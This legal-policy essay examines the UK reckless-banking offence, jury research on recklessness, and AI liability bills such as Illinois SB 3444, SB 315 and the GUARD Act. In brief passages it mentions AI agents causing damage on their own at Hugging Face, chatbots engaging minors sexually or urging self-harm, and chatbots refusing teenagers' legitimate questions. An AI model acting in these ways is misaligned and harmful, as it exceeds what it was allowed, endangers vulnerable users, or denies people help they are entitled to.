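"Failure" includes insolvency and a rescue under the Bank of England's special powers, so a manager can commit the offence even if no depositor loses money. The explanatory notes to the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* add that the decision may cause another bank or investment firm in the same group to fail.

In England and Wales, only the regulators, a government minister or someone with the chief public prosecutor's consent can start a case. A shareholder therefore needs that consent to bring a private prosecution, which spares executives some needless investigations. The Treasury can also restrict the regulators' power to prosecute.

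Lawyers call the section 36 offence reckless banking, but the section does not use the word "reckless", and its awareness element is weaker than that of ordinary recklessness. The manager need only have been aware of "a risk" that the bank would fail, and the risk need not be serious. Almost any large takeover or move into a new kind of lending carries some such risk, and a competent manager knows it. Board minutes that record the risk can become evidence against the manager, just as a laboratory's test results can become evidence against its executives.

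The conduct element therefore gives careful managers most of their protection. As with gross negligence, a jury compares the manager's conduct with that of a reasonable senior banker and may convict only if it falls far below that standard, so poor judgment alone is not enough. The offence also requires awareness of the danger, so even a very incompetent manager who never noticed it commits no offence.

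The same Act's regulatory rules for senior managers were originally harsher. When a bank broke the rules, the senior manager responsible for that area was guilty of misconduct unless he or she satisfied the regulator that reasonable steps had been taken. Parliament dropped this reversed burden in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate. Misconduct is punished with fines and bans, whereas the section 36 offence can lead to prison, so the case for making the prosecution prove fault is stronger under section 36.

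### Why Parliament set the threshold high

The idea came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of both Houses set up in July 2012 after banks manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The Commission also studied the collapse of the bank HBOS. In its final report, in June 2013, it criticised senior bankers for taking too little personal responsibility and called for a crime of reckless misconduct in the management of a bank. It accepted that convictions would be difficult but thought the offence would give senior bankers pause.

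The government agreed, and limited the offence to people responsible for managing a bank and its key risks, as the law firm CMS's *The Banking Standards Report* explains. Some lawyers supported the principle. Devereux Chambers' *Risk, recklessness and policing the financial markets* (2015) argued that the criminal law could properly have covered much of the blatant recklessness behind the securitisation scandals, in which banks packaged loans and sold them to investors.

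A high threshold suits banking because the business consists of taking risks. A bank can fail because of a panic or a recession that hardly anyone foresaw. If simple negligence were an offence, the directors of every failed bank could face prosecution. Boards might then refuse sensible loans, or capable people might turn down board seats.

Requiring the bank to fail also limits the offence to the worst outcomes, but makes guilt depend on luck. If two managers take the same indefensible gamble and only one bank collapses, only that bank's manager has committed the offence. This weakens deterrence considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that a gamble has a 5% chance of destroying the bank and that a prosecutor would then have a 10% chance of convicting the manager. The overall chance of conviction is 0.5%, so with the sanction of 300 from the earlier example, the expected sanction is 1.5,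 which would not deter a manager who expected a benefit of 8.

### Ten years without a known prosecution

The offence came into force on 7 March 2016. By early December 2026, no prosecution under it appeared to have become public.

Critics had expected this. The Law Gazette described the offence as sabre-rattling before it took effect, and City AM's *Jail bankers for failure* (2016) called it an "unworkable paper tiger" on the day it took effect. The barrister Peter Doyle was more cautious in *The Reckless Senior Banker*, writing that it remained to be seen whether the offence would hold reckless bankers to account.

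The critics had good reasons. Investigators have rarely obtained evidence of what board members knew about dishonesty below them. According to a paper on the FCA's website, the Director of the Serious Fraud Office found that the incriminating emails stopped somewhere in middle management. Causation is also hard to prove, because a prosecutor has to show that a particular decision caused the bank to fail, and a large bank usually fails after years of decisions by many people, often during a wider crisis.

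Supporters can answer that an offence may work without convictions if executives change their behaviour to avoid committing it. The paper on the FCA's website expresses the hope that senior bankers will think twice. Prosecutions of bankers were common in Britain by the end of the nineteenth century, and although they did not always succeed, the historian James Taylor credits them with restoring confidence in the markets and showing that the justice system was fair. But these benefits came from public trials, so an offence that is never prosecuted cannot produce them. Taylor himself doubted that the new offence would achieve much.

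The lack of prosecutions does little to settle the argument, because few British banks have failed since 2016. The best-known case is Silicon Valley Bank UK, which the Bank of England used its rescue powers to sell to HSBC for £1 in March 2023. That counts as a failure under the Act, but the trouble began at the bank's American parent, and section 36 does not cover decisions about how to run an American bank. If British bankers have become more careful, tighter capital rules and the forced separation of high-street banking from investment banking may explain the change at least as well as the offence does.

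Regulators can discipline senior managers under a much less demanding test than the criminal one, yet in roughly the first five years of the new regime they completed only one case about conduct after the regime began. The high criminal threshold is therefore not the only reason for the shortage of cases.

Section 36 seems to be a weak threat, judging by its wording, which is better evidence than its record. One advantage of this weakness is that the offence has probably not frightened many careful bankers.

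The offence may soon become harder to use. The law currently requires a bank to file a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and a prosecutor could use this statement to connect a named executive with a decision. A Financial Services and Markets Bill that was before the House of Lords in July 2026 would leave the regulators to decide when a bank must file one, according to *SMCR+ View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

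### Can ordinary people recognise recklessness?

A recklessness floor protects a careless but honest executive only if jurors can tell carelessness from recklessness. Much of the evidence on whether they can comes from experiments on the Model Penal Code, a 1962 American model statute that has influenced the criminal law of most states. Its four guilty states of mind are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence, the top four rungs of the ladder described earlier.

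For *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues wrote 30 short stories about a man named John who causes some harm, such as dropping planks on a trail where two cyclists then crash. Each story had five versions that differed only in John's state of mind. In the reckless version, he knows there is a substantial risk that cyclists will hit the planks but leaves them there anyway, and in the fifth version he is blameless. The researchers recruited 1,326 American adults online for the whole series of experiments. In the experiment most relevant here, 201 of them read one version of each story, with the legal definitions in front of them, and picked the definition they thought fitted John.

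People recognised purposeful harm 78% of the time and blameless harm 88% of the time. They did much worse on the mental states in between, choosing correctly for 50% of the knowing stories, 48% of the negligent ones and only 40% of the reckless ones. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. Nine professors of criminal law sorted all 150 versions, and even they matched the intended answer only 84% of the time.

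Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, tested whether clearer language would help, using 1,613 new participants. They first simplified the definitions, for example by removing "consciously disregards" and "unjustified" from the definition of recklessness. Among the 96 people who sorted stories using the new definitions, accuracy rose to 47% for recklessness and 63% for negligence. In a later experiment they also reworded the reckless stories, which raised accuracy to 59%, their best result for recklessness.

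The best-known finding is that people confuse knowing with reckless conduct. In the 2011 experiment, participants labelled reckless stories "knowing" slightly more often than "reckless". Participants in 2014 also wanted to punish the two almost equally, giving knowing conduct 4.9 and reckless conduct 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 9, against 3.4 for negligence. This confusion matters a great deal in American homicide law, where the distinction can determine whether a defendant gets a long prison sentence or probation. It matters much less for an offence that requires at least recklessness, because a defendant who acted knowingly is also guilty.

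For that kind of offence, the important error is placing a story on the wrong side of the floor. The following shares combine the answers from both studies to show how often people did so.

| John's actual state of mind | Judged reckless or worse, 2011 | Judged reckless or worse, 2014 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 97% | 96% |
| Knowing | 89% | 87% |
| Reckless | 87% | 89% |
| Negligent | 38% | 27% |
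| Blameless | 4% | 9% |

On these figures, a recklessness floor protects blameless people well but negligent people much less reliably. Participants classed negligent people as reckless or worse in a quarter to two-fifths of their answers, but treated a reckless John as negligent or blameless in only 11% to 13%. Jurors' confusion is therefore a greater risk to an executive who honestly overlooked a danger than a benefit to a reckless one.

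One juror's error does not by itself convict a defendant, because an English jury normally has twelve members, at least ten of whom must agree. Discussion may correct some mistakes, but it will not correct all of them, because the jurors have heard the same evidence and may share the same misunderstanding.

The experiments were also easier than a trial because the stories stated what John was thinking, whereas real jurors have to infer it from emails, meetings and conflicting testimony. The stories were too simple to predict a trial like a bank executive's, because John never had a good reason for taking the risk. A banker or an AI developer almost always has one, and the main dispute would be whether it was good enough.

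Other research is mixed. According to Ginther and colleagues, University of Washington researchers found in 1992 that students could reliably separate only purpose from negligence, while experiments by Paul Robinson and John Darley in the same decade found that people did punish knowing conduct more than reckless conduct. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), a follow-up study, found that lay people applied the four categories largely as the Code assumes when judging whether a defendant knew an existing fact, such as what was in a briefcase.

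*Contrasting Guilty Minds* criticises the method behind the error rates above, because jurors in American criminal cases generally answer a yes-or-no question rather than choosing from a list of mental states, and they may understand "recklessly" differently depending on which alternatives they have in mind. The rates may therefore be too high or too low for a real trial, but they are still a reason to doubt that a single word in a statute will separate careful defendants from reckless ones.

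A study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley, which Ginther and colleagues also describe, used a scenario closer to an executive's position. Participants judged an employer whose worker suffered an electric shock during an emergency repair, and the researchers varied how likely the employer had thought an injury was. Even when the employer put the chance at 3%, 35% of participants concluded that he had acted intentionally. The case was civil, but the result suggests that some jurors treat knowingly taking a small risk much like intending the harm.

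### How a disaster changes the judgment

Every jury in a section 36 trial would know that the bank had failed, because there is no offence unless the bank fails. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias).

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight bias affects legal judgments. They asked some participants whether a city should take extra precautions against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. Other participants received parallel evidence, presented as a trial held after a flood. Most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions, and they gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A procedure designed to reduce the bias had no significant effect.

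That experiment dealt with negligence, but hindsight could also distort a recklessness trial. A juror who thinks the disaster was obvious may infer that the executive foresaw it, and may judge the precautions more harshly. *Sorting Guilty Minds* and *The Language of Mens Rea* cannot show how large the effect is, because all of John's stories ended by stating what harm followed.

Prosecutors also single out the warnings that came true. Suppose a company's staff write 50 memos, each raising a serious objection to a planned release and each with a 2% chance of being right. On average one will be right, and the prosecutor will show that memo to the jury. The defence can produce the other 49 to show that the first did not stand out at the time, but the jury may then conclude that the company habitually ignored its staff. A written explanation of why management overruled each objection, made before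 anyone knew the outcome, would help a careful executive more than any explanation given at trial.

### An AI executive under the same test

Suppose Parliament copied section 36 for frontier developers and replaced the failure of a bank with a major loss of life. A developer's testing team tells the chief executive in a memo that the new model can help an unskilled person break into hospital networks, and that the filter meant to block such requests misses one in 50. The team asks for six more weeks to improve the filter, but the chief executive releases the model on schedule with the filter unchanged. Two months later a criminal gang uses the model to shut down several hospitals, and patients die.

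The decision is easy to prove here because one person made it. Many releases involve several decisions by different people. One committee may approve a limited trial, another may open the model to paying customers, and an engineer may later connect it to new tools. The wording on failing to prevent a decision would help a prosecutor charge other executives, but the one most at risk of prosecution might be the head of safety, who receives every warning and may have the power to stop a release. That risk could discourage conscientious people from taking the job.

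The memo would also prove awareness, provided that the chief executive read it. If a manager had reduced it to a line saying that the remaining risk was acceptable, the evidence of awareness would not reach board level, as the Serious Fraud Office found with banks. But section 36 requires awareness only of "a risk". Leading AI companies publish reports about the severe harm their models might do, so a prosecutor could argue that every chief executive in the industry meets that test without reading any memo. The awareness requirement would therefore separate reckless executives from careful ones even less well in AI than in banking. A recklessness test that requires awareness of a serious risk, as some American AI bills do, would separate them better.

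Proving that the conduct fell far below a reasonable standard would be much harder. A jury can measure a banker's decision against detailed rules on capital and lending and decades of supervision. For a frontier model, expert witnesses would disagree about whether a filter that misses one request in 50 was acceptable and whether six more weeks would have improved it. If competitors had released similar models with similar filters, the defence would cite them as evidence of what the industry considered reasonable.

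Banks now face a version of this problem. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance that Simmons & Simmons summarise, warned that firms may struggle to show meaningful human control over increasingly autonomous systems, which also makes it hard for senior managers to show that they took reasonable steps. Regulators have not yet settled what those steps are.

Causation would be a serious obstacle in the hospital case. English courts generally hold that a free, deliberate and informed act by another adult breaks the chain of causation, and the gang chose to attack. The defence would add that the gang could have used a rival's model. Parliament could ease this requirement by punishing a release that "contributes to" a disaster, but a developer could then be liable for many crimes committed by its users.

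The obstacle largely disappears if the model does the damage by itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because no human criminal comes between the executive's decision and the harm. The trial would then be mainly about whether the precautions fell far below what was reasonable, which is the hardest element to prove.

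## American AI bills that turn on recklessness

Two American AI bills of 2026 refer explicitly to recklessness, whereas section 36 punishes reckless bankers without using the word "reckless". Illinois Senate Bill 3444 (SB 3444) would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot with reckless disregard for the fact that it harms minors in certain ways. Neither bill defines recklessness, so courts would have to define it.

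### What SB 3444 would protect

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill is formally titled, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets three conditions:

- It did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol on its website, and adhered to the protocol before releasing the model.
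- It published a transparency report when it released the model.

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through somebody creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human had done it. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or its computing cost exceeded $100 million.

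The harm threshold oddly lets every family sue if a developer's carelessness kills 99 people and injures nobody else, but shields the developer from all of their claims if it kills 100. Damages already deter too little at that scale, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Supporters could answer that only claims of that size threaten to ruin a large developer, so those claims are the most likely to keep a useful model off the market.

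The two publication conditions do not apply if the developer does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it has already evaluated. Many releases are updates of earlier models, and the developer makes this judgment itself.

A developer that has written a broadly similar protocol can also qualify by being deemed compliant. It can promise to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements for general-purpose models, which come from codes of practice under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Or it can enter an agreement with a federal agency that gives the agency access to its models, facilitates evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks, and lets the government release information about models already on the market. Under a separate clause, compliance with another state's substantially similar framework also counts.

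Neither of the two main routes to the Illinois shield depends on how safe the model is. The European route only requires a developer to agree to be bound, and a developer that broke the agreement might not lose the shield. On the federal route, a developer would still qualify even if the agency tested its model and found it dangerous, whereas the licensing bills before Congress would let a regulator refuse approval. A bad test result would still help victims prove recklessness, because the developer would have known about it.

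A defence lawyer could also use the drafting to argue that the shield covers even a reckless developer. A developer on either route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which includes the condition about intention and recklessness as well as the two about documents. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would also protect a developer that had intended the disaster.

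### Would the shield stop a prosecution?

The bill does not define "held liable". PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, treated the shield as purely civil. That is the more natural reading, because the bill describes itself as an act "concerning business" and mentions crimes only to describe what a model might do. But the drafters did not write "civilly liable", and lawyers speak of criminal liability as readily as civil liability.

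Involuntary manslaughter in Illinois requires recklessness, so a safe harbour that excludes reckless conduct would not block that charge. It could block charges that require only negligence or no fault. An Illinois statute cannot prevent prosecution by the federal government or other states.

The bill might protect executives less than their companies. It defines a developer as a person or organisation that has trained or started to train a frontier model. A chief executive who approved a release does not obviously fit that definition, so victims who could not sue the company might sue the chief executive instead.

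The bill also does not specify who has to prove recklessness. PPC Land assumed that victims would, but courts often require a party that relies on an exemption to show that it qualifies. In that case, the developer would have to prove that it had not been reckless.

### A protocol that nobody checks

The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model for critical harm and how it would respond, but the developer has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. A developer could therefore stop monitoring the day after launch and keep its protection from liability, unless stopping was itself reckless.

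The protocol must contain a high-level summary of the developer's tests, risk thresholds, precautions and cybersecurity, but no clause requires these to reduce the risk to any particular level. The developer must set out "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it could comply by saying it will not use any. It can redact trade secrets and security details without explaining why. Elena Gurevich, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, complained that the bill reduced liability to "compliance rituals".

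No agency or auditor would review the documents, and the bill sets no penalty for a poor protocol. A developer on the federal route must certify to the state attorney general that it has the required agreement. A false certificate violates the Act but carries no penalty either. A court would be the first to properly check compliance, when the developer claimed the shield after a disaster.

The publication conditions have one merit, which is that they give developers a reason to test for dangers. If liability depended only on recklessness, a developer that never looked for dangers would be less exposed than one that found them. SB 3444 would require the developer to publish a summary of its test results, so a developer that had run no tests would normally lose the protection. But the developer chooses how thorough the tests are. A shallow test meets the condition as well as a thorough one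 does, and may produce fewer warnings that could later prove recklessness.

### The argument over the shield

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for the bill. According to PPC Land, she warned that a patchwork of state requirements "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", and argued that state laws work best when they lead towards a federal system. That is a good reason to let developers file one set of documents in several places, but not to leave victims of a careless developer without compensation.

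OpenAI also argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. This overdeterrence argument is weaker for damages than for prison. Developers that take reasonable care are already not liable for negligence, so the shield would mainly help those that don't. Careful developers would also benefit, because juries make mistakes and some product liability is strict, meaning it applies even to developers that took reasonable care. Another Illinois bill from the same session, HB 5044, would have made chatbot providers strictly liable for harms their chatbots cause, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported it.

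Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That overstates the protection, since developers would remain liable if they were reckless or if the harm fell below the threshold.

The law professor Anat Lior made a more precise objection to Munis. She said that companies' state of mind typically does not matter when they carry on highly dangerous activities, and that it would be very hard to prove that a company did something intentionally with AI. Recklessness is easier to prove than intention, but victims would still need evidence of what managers knew. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, said that companies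 would get "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. Nuclear companies similarly fund shared insurance pools under the Price-Anderson Act, which paid out roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Compulsory insurance seems a better answer to developers' fear of ruin than SB 3444, because it would reduce that fear and still compensate victims. Weil warned against borrowing the nuclear model without nuclear-style regulation, because scientists do not yet agree on what would prevent an AI disaster.

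Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposed the bill, said 90% of people polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, did not mention recklessness or safety documents, so the result measures opposition to a blanket exemption.

By mid-April Cunningham was backing away from his bill's main effect. He wrote to Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would go on holding corporations responsible for negligence. The bill has not left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of its progress, shows four successive deadlines and then a return to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Legislators could still revive it before their term ends in January 2027.

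### What Illinois enacted instead

Cutinello reported that Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented at a hearing. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have applied to frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and to large chatbot providers. It would have barred large frontier developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It has no clause making developers liable if their model injures a child or causes severe emotional distress, although Munis wrote that it would. It would have required chatbot providers to plan for such harms and to report deaths and injuries, with civil penalties for failing to comply.

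SB 3261 was still in the Senate in mid-May with no recorded vote, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *SB 3261* (2026). Edly-Allen also sponsored SB 315, which she described as balancing AI's "great promise" with its "possible peril", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

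The table compares the three bills as they apply to a large frontier developer, using the Senate-passed text of SB 315.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it follow its own plan? | Only before release, to earn the shield | Yes | Yes |
| Must the plan be good enough? | No | Yes, it must be able to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk | No |
| Independent audit | None | Every year | Every year from 2028 |
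| Maximum civil penalty | None stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Shield from liability | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | Stayed in committee | No recorded vote | Law |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly strict audit rules. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

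The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Nobody has to certify that the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a developer could pass the audit by following a weak one. SB 3261 would have gone further on this point, although its test of "unreasonable" risk would have left developers unsure which risks a court would accept.

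SB 315 also allows deemed compliance, in which a developer satisfies the Illinois law by meeting federal rules, but its conditions are tighter than SB 3444's. The state must first designate a federal law or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the Illinois law's or stricter, including on audits. A developer that opts for the federal rules is protected only to the extent that it meets them, and failing to meet them also violates the Illinois law.

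SB 315 leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place, so none of this protects a developer from a lawsuit or a prosecution under other laws. Either side at a trial could use an audit report or a laboratory's own test results as evidence.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with supporters from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The committee also replaced the bill's whole text. The version reported to the full Senate on 11 May shows both the old wording and the new (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026).

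The original sexual-content offence applied to anyone who designed, developed or made available a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. Every general-purpose chatbot poses some risk of that kind, and every competent developer knows it, so the mental element would have protected almost nobody. The awareness test for bankers has the same weakness.

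The current text has two narrower offences. Both punish a person who makes a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it does one of the following:

- It engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes or simulates such conduct to them erotically, or gives them certain erotic material.
- It solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out homicide or other imminent unlawful violence.

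Dropping "design" and "develop" protects testing. A laboratory can try to provoke a prototype into this behaviour without committing either offence, because the prototype is not publicly available. Britain's rejected chatbot offences needed a separate defence for such tests.

A careful developer could still be liable. Suppose a company's tests show its chatbot giving in to one in a million attempts by minors to start an erotic role play. The company releases it, knowing that with enough users this will sometimes happen. A prosecutor could say that the company knew the chatbot "engages minors" in such conduct. The defence would reply that the phrase describes what a chatbot regularly does, not a rare failure. If the court accepted the prosecutor's reading, good precautions might not help, because a jury can weigh precautions and benefits when it judges recklessness but not when it judges knowledge.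 A compliance defence would solve this problem, but the criminal section doesn't contain one.

The maximum penalty is a fine of $250,000 per offence, up from $100,000 in the original version, with no prison term. The bill does not make clear whether releasing a chatbot to millions of minors is one offence or many. If it is one, the fine would hardly deter a frontier developer, although general federal sentencing law may allow a larger fine based on the defendant's gain or the victims' loss. The offences apply to "any person", so a prosecutor could charge an executive who made the chatbot available. Without a prison term, the main threat to that executive would be the disgrace of a conviction, and the law is less likely to deter careful developers from useful work.

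The bill also bans minors from using AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate a lasting personal or emotional relationship, and requires providers to check users' ages. The replacement text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), sets civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each breach of these duties. Checking ages would be good evidence that a provider had not recklessly disregarded harm to minors, though it is not a defence to the criminal offences.

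The digital-rights group EFF criticised the original bill as a surveillance and censorship regime that could impose age checks on nearly every public chatbot. The committee partly addressed this objection by limiting the compulsory checks to AI companions. But the bill's criminal offences still cover ordinary chatbots, so a cautious provider might check everyone's age anyway, or have its chatbot refuse teenagers' legitimate questions about sex or suicide.

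The bill is waiting for a vote of the full Senate, according to the campaign page *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, and has a companion in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8623. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Where a shield ends and where a crime begins

The two bills differ most in how they treat a developer that was careless but not reckless. Under the GUARD Act, that developer has committed no crime, but a child's family could still sue it for negligence because the bill gives it no immunity from civil suits. Under SB 3444, the same developer would owe no damages to the victims of a catastrophe if it had published the required documents.

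Requiring recklessness makes sense for a crime because conviction brings disgrace and often prison, and civil damages can still deter ordinary carelessness. SB 3444 would remove those damages for the worst disasters without creating any new crime or penalty for carelessness in their place. The recklessness requirement in the GUARD Act, by contrast, only limits whom the state can punish.

Recklessness may also mean different things in civil and criminal cases. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the US Supreme Court observed that criminal law generally treats people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk, while civil law generally also includes those who ignore a risk so obvious that they should have known of it. If Illinois judges followed the civil approach, a developer that missed an obvious risk could lose its protection from liability there, but it might be acquitted under the GUARD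 Act because nobody at the company had noticed the risk.

The gap is wider because civil and criminal courts apply different standards of proof. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a company's managers understood a warning and ignored it. A civil court, applying the balance of probabilities, would treat the company as reckless and remove the shield. A criminal jury, which needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, should acquit if its members can tell recklessness from negligence. The experiments with John and his planks give some reason to doubt that they can.

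## Failure-to-prevent offences and the defence of reasonable precautions

Britain's failure-to-prevent offences spare jurors the task of telling recklessness from negligence, because they don't depend on what anybody at the company was thinking. A company is guilty if someone acting for it commits a particular crime, unless the company proves that it had suitable procedures for stopping such crimes. Parliament has used the model against bribery, tax evasion and fraud, and in August 2026 Slabe proposed a version for AI.

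### The bribery and fraud offences

Section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010* came into force in July 2011, and section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* in September 2025. Both concern crimes by people and firms "associated" with a company, including its employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for it.

| | Bribery (section 7) | Fraud (section 199) |
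|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Companies and partnerships of any size with a business link to the UK | Those that meet two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, more than 250 employees |
| What the prosecution must prove | An associate paid or offered a bribe to win business or an advantage for the company | An associate committed a listed fraud, intending to benefit the company or its clients |
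| Penalty | Fine | Fine |

The prosecution must prove the bribe or the fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but it need not have charged the person who committed it. The company then has to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities. For bribery, section 7 requires it to show that it had "adequate procedures designed to prevent persons associated with" it from bribing. For fraud, it must show that it had "such prevention procedures as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect", or that it was reasonable to have none. Managers' ignorance of the crime is no defence to either charge.

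Lawyers have disagreed about whether "adequate" is stricter than "reasonable". The Ministry of Justice's official guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, describes a full defence for a company that had adequate procedures "despite a particular case of bribery". It thus rejects the literal reading of "adequate", under which procedures that failed to prevent a bribe were not adequate. Baroness Bowles, a Liberal Democrat peer, recalled in a 2021 debate that Parliament had originally thought "adequate" the less strict standard (speech in Parallel Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010*). A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 concluded that the two words meant the same thing. The government broadly agreed, but left the final answer to the courts.

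### Guidance without a guarantee

Both Acts require ministers to publish guidance on prevention. The fraud guidance sets out six principles, which mirror those for bribery: proportionate procedures, commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review. Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud* reports that even strict compliance with the guidance gives a company no "safe harbour". A jury can decide that a company followed all six principles and still did too little.

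The 2019 committee wanted more certainty for small firms, so it asked ministers to suggest procedures that would probably give these firms a good defence. Ministers refused and told companies to consult lawyers or trade bodies, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019). The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes the largest bribery and fraud cases, had once advised individual companies on their plans, which is a mild form of advance approval. The committee said the SFO should not resume this practice.

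This vagueness may have made companies too cautious. The committee thought the Act might at first have had "an overly deterrent effect" on corporate hospitality, such as taking clients to lunch. It gave no figures, and the Act's ordinary bribery offences probably contributed as much as section 7. Even so, the committee's view carries some weight because it called the Act exemplary, and parliamentary committees rarely acknowledge overdeterrence in Acts they praise.

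Ministers had a reasonable argument for refusing a fixed list of precautions. Companies face different risks, and a list would tempt them to do only what was on it. CMS quotes SFO guidance in which the SFO says it looks beyond written policies to "how policies and procedures translate into conduct on the ground". That is a sensible test of real care, but a company can't be sure in advance that it will pass.

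### Why the burden of proof is disputed

The usual reason for reversing the burden of proof is that the company holds the evidence, and that reason is especially strong here. To prove that procedures were inadequate, the prosecution would have to search a large organisation to establish what nobody had done. A company also chooses its agents and profits from their work, so it seems fair to ask it to account for how it supervised them.

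However, a reversed burden of proof lets a jury convict despite serious doubts. Any gaps in the evidence also count against the company, even innocent ones caused by staff leaving or files going missing.

The argument from access to evidence is weaker than it looks. The Serious Fraud Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) explains that the office can compel people to answer questions and produce documents, and that refusing is a crime. Once investigators have the company's files, they know much the same facts as the company.

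English judges consider what is at stake for the defendant. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case with a possible life sentence, the House of Lords favoured reading "prove" as requiring only some evidence. In *R v Davies* (2002), a workplace-safety prosecution, the Court of Appeal upheld placing the full burden of proof on the defendant, partly because the offence was regulatory and carried no prison term. Failure-to-prevent offences are closer to *Davies* because they too lead only to a fine.

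Defendants can succeed under a reversed burden, though it is hard to predict when. In one asbestos case, Squibb Group had to prove that it had done all that was reasonably practicable to protect people. The jury convicted it on one count and acquitted it on another. Squibb argued that the evidence gave no rational basis for the difference, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, according to Crimeline's *Squibb Group Limited [2019] EWCA Crim 227*.

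### Skansen: a small firm before a jury

*R v Skansen Interiors* (2018) appears to be the only case in which a jury has decided whether a company's procedures were adequate under section 7. Skansen refurbished offices in and around London and had about 30 staff in a single room. *The jury is out on compliance in the first test*, by CMS, a law firm that acted in the case, gives the fullest account.

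In 2013 Skansen won two contracts together worth £6 million. It then paid £10,000 to a company linked to a project manager on the client's side of the tender, on invoices for drawings and advice that were never supplied. A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, distrusted the managing director's explanation of the payment and began an investigation. He also introduced the company's first anti-bribery policy. The managing director agreed to follow it but tried to send another £29,000 a few days later.

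Skansen stopped that payment, dismissed the managing director and reported the matter to the police. It voluntarily handed over its documents, including confidential legal advice. The police interviewed the company itself about 20 months later, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) charged it under section 7. The managing director and the project manager pleaded guilty to bribery offences.

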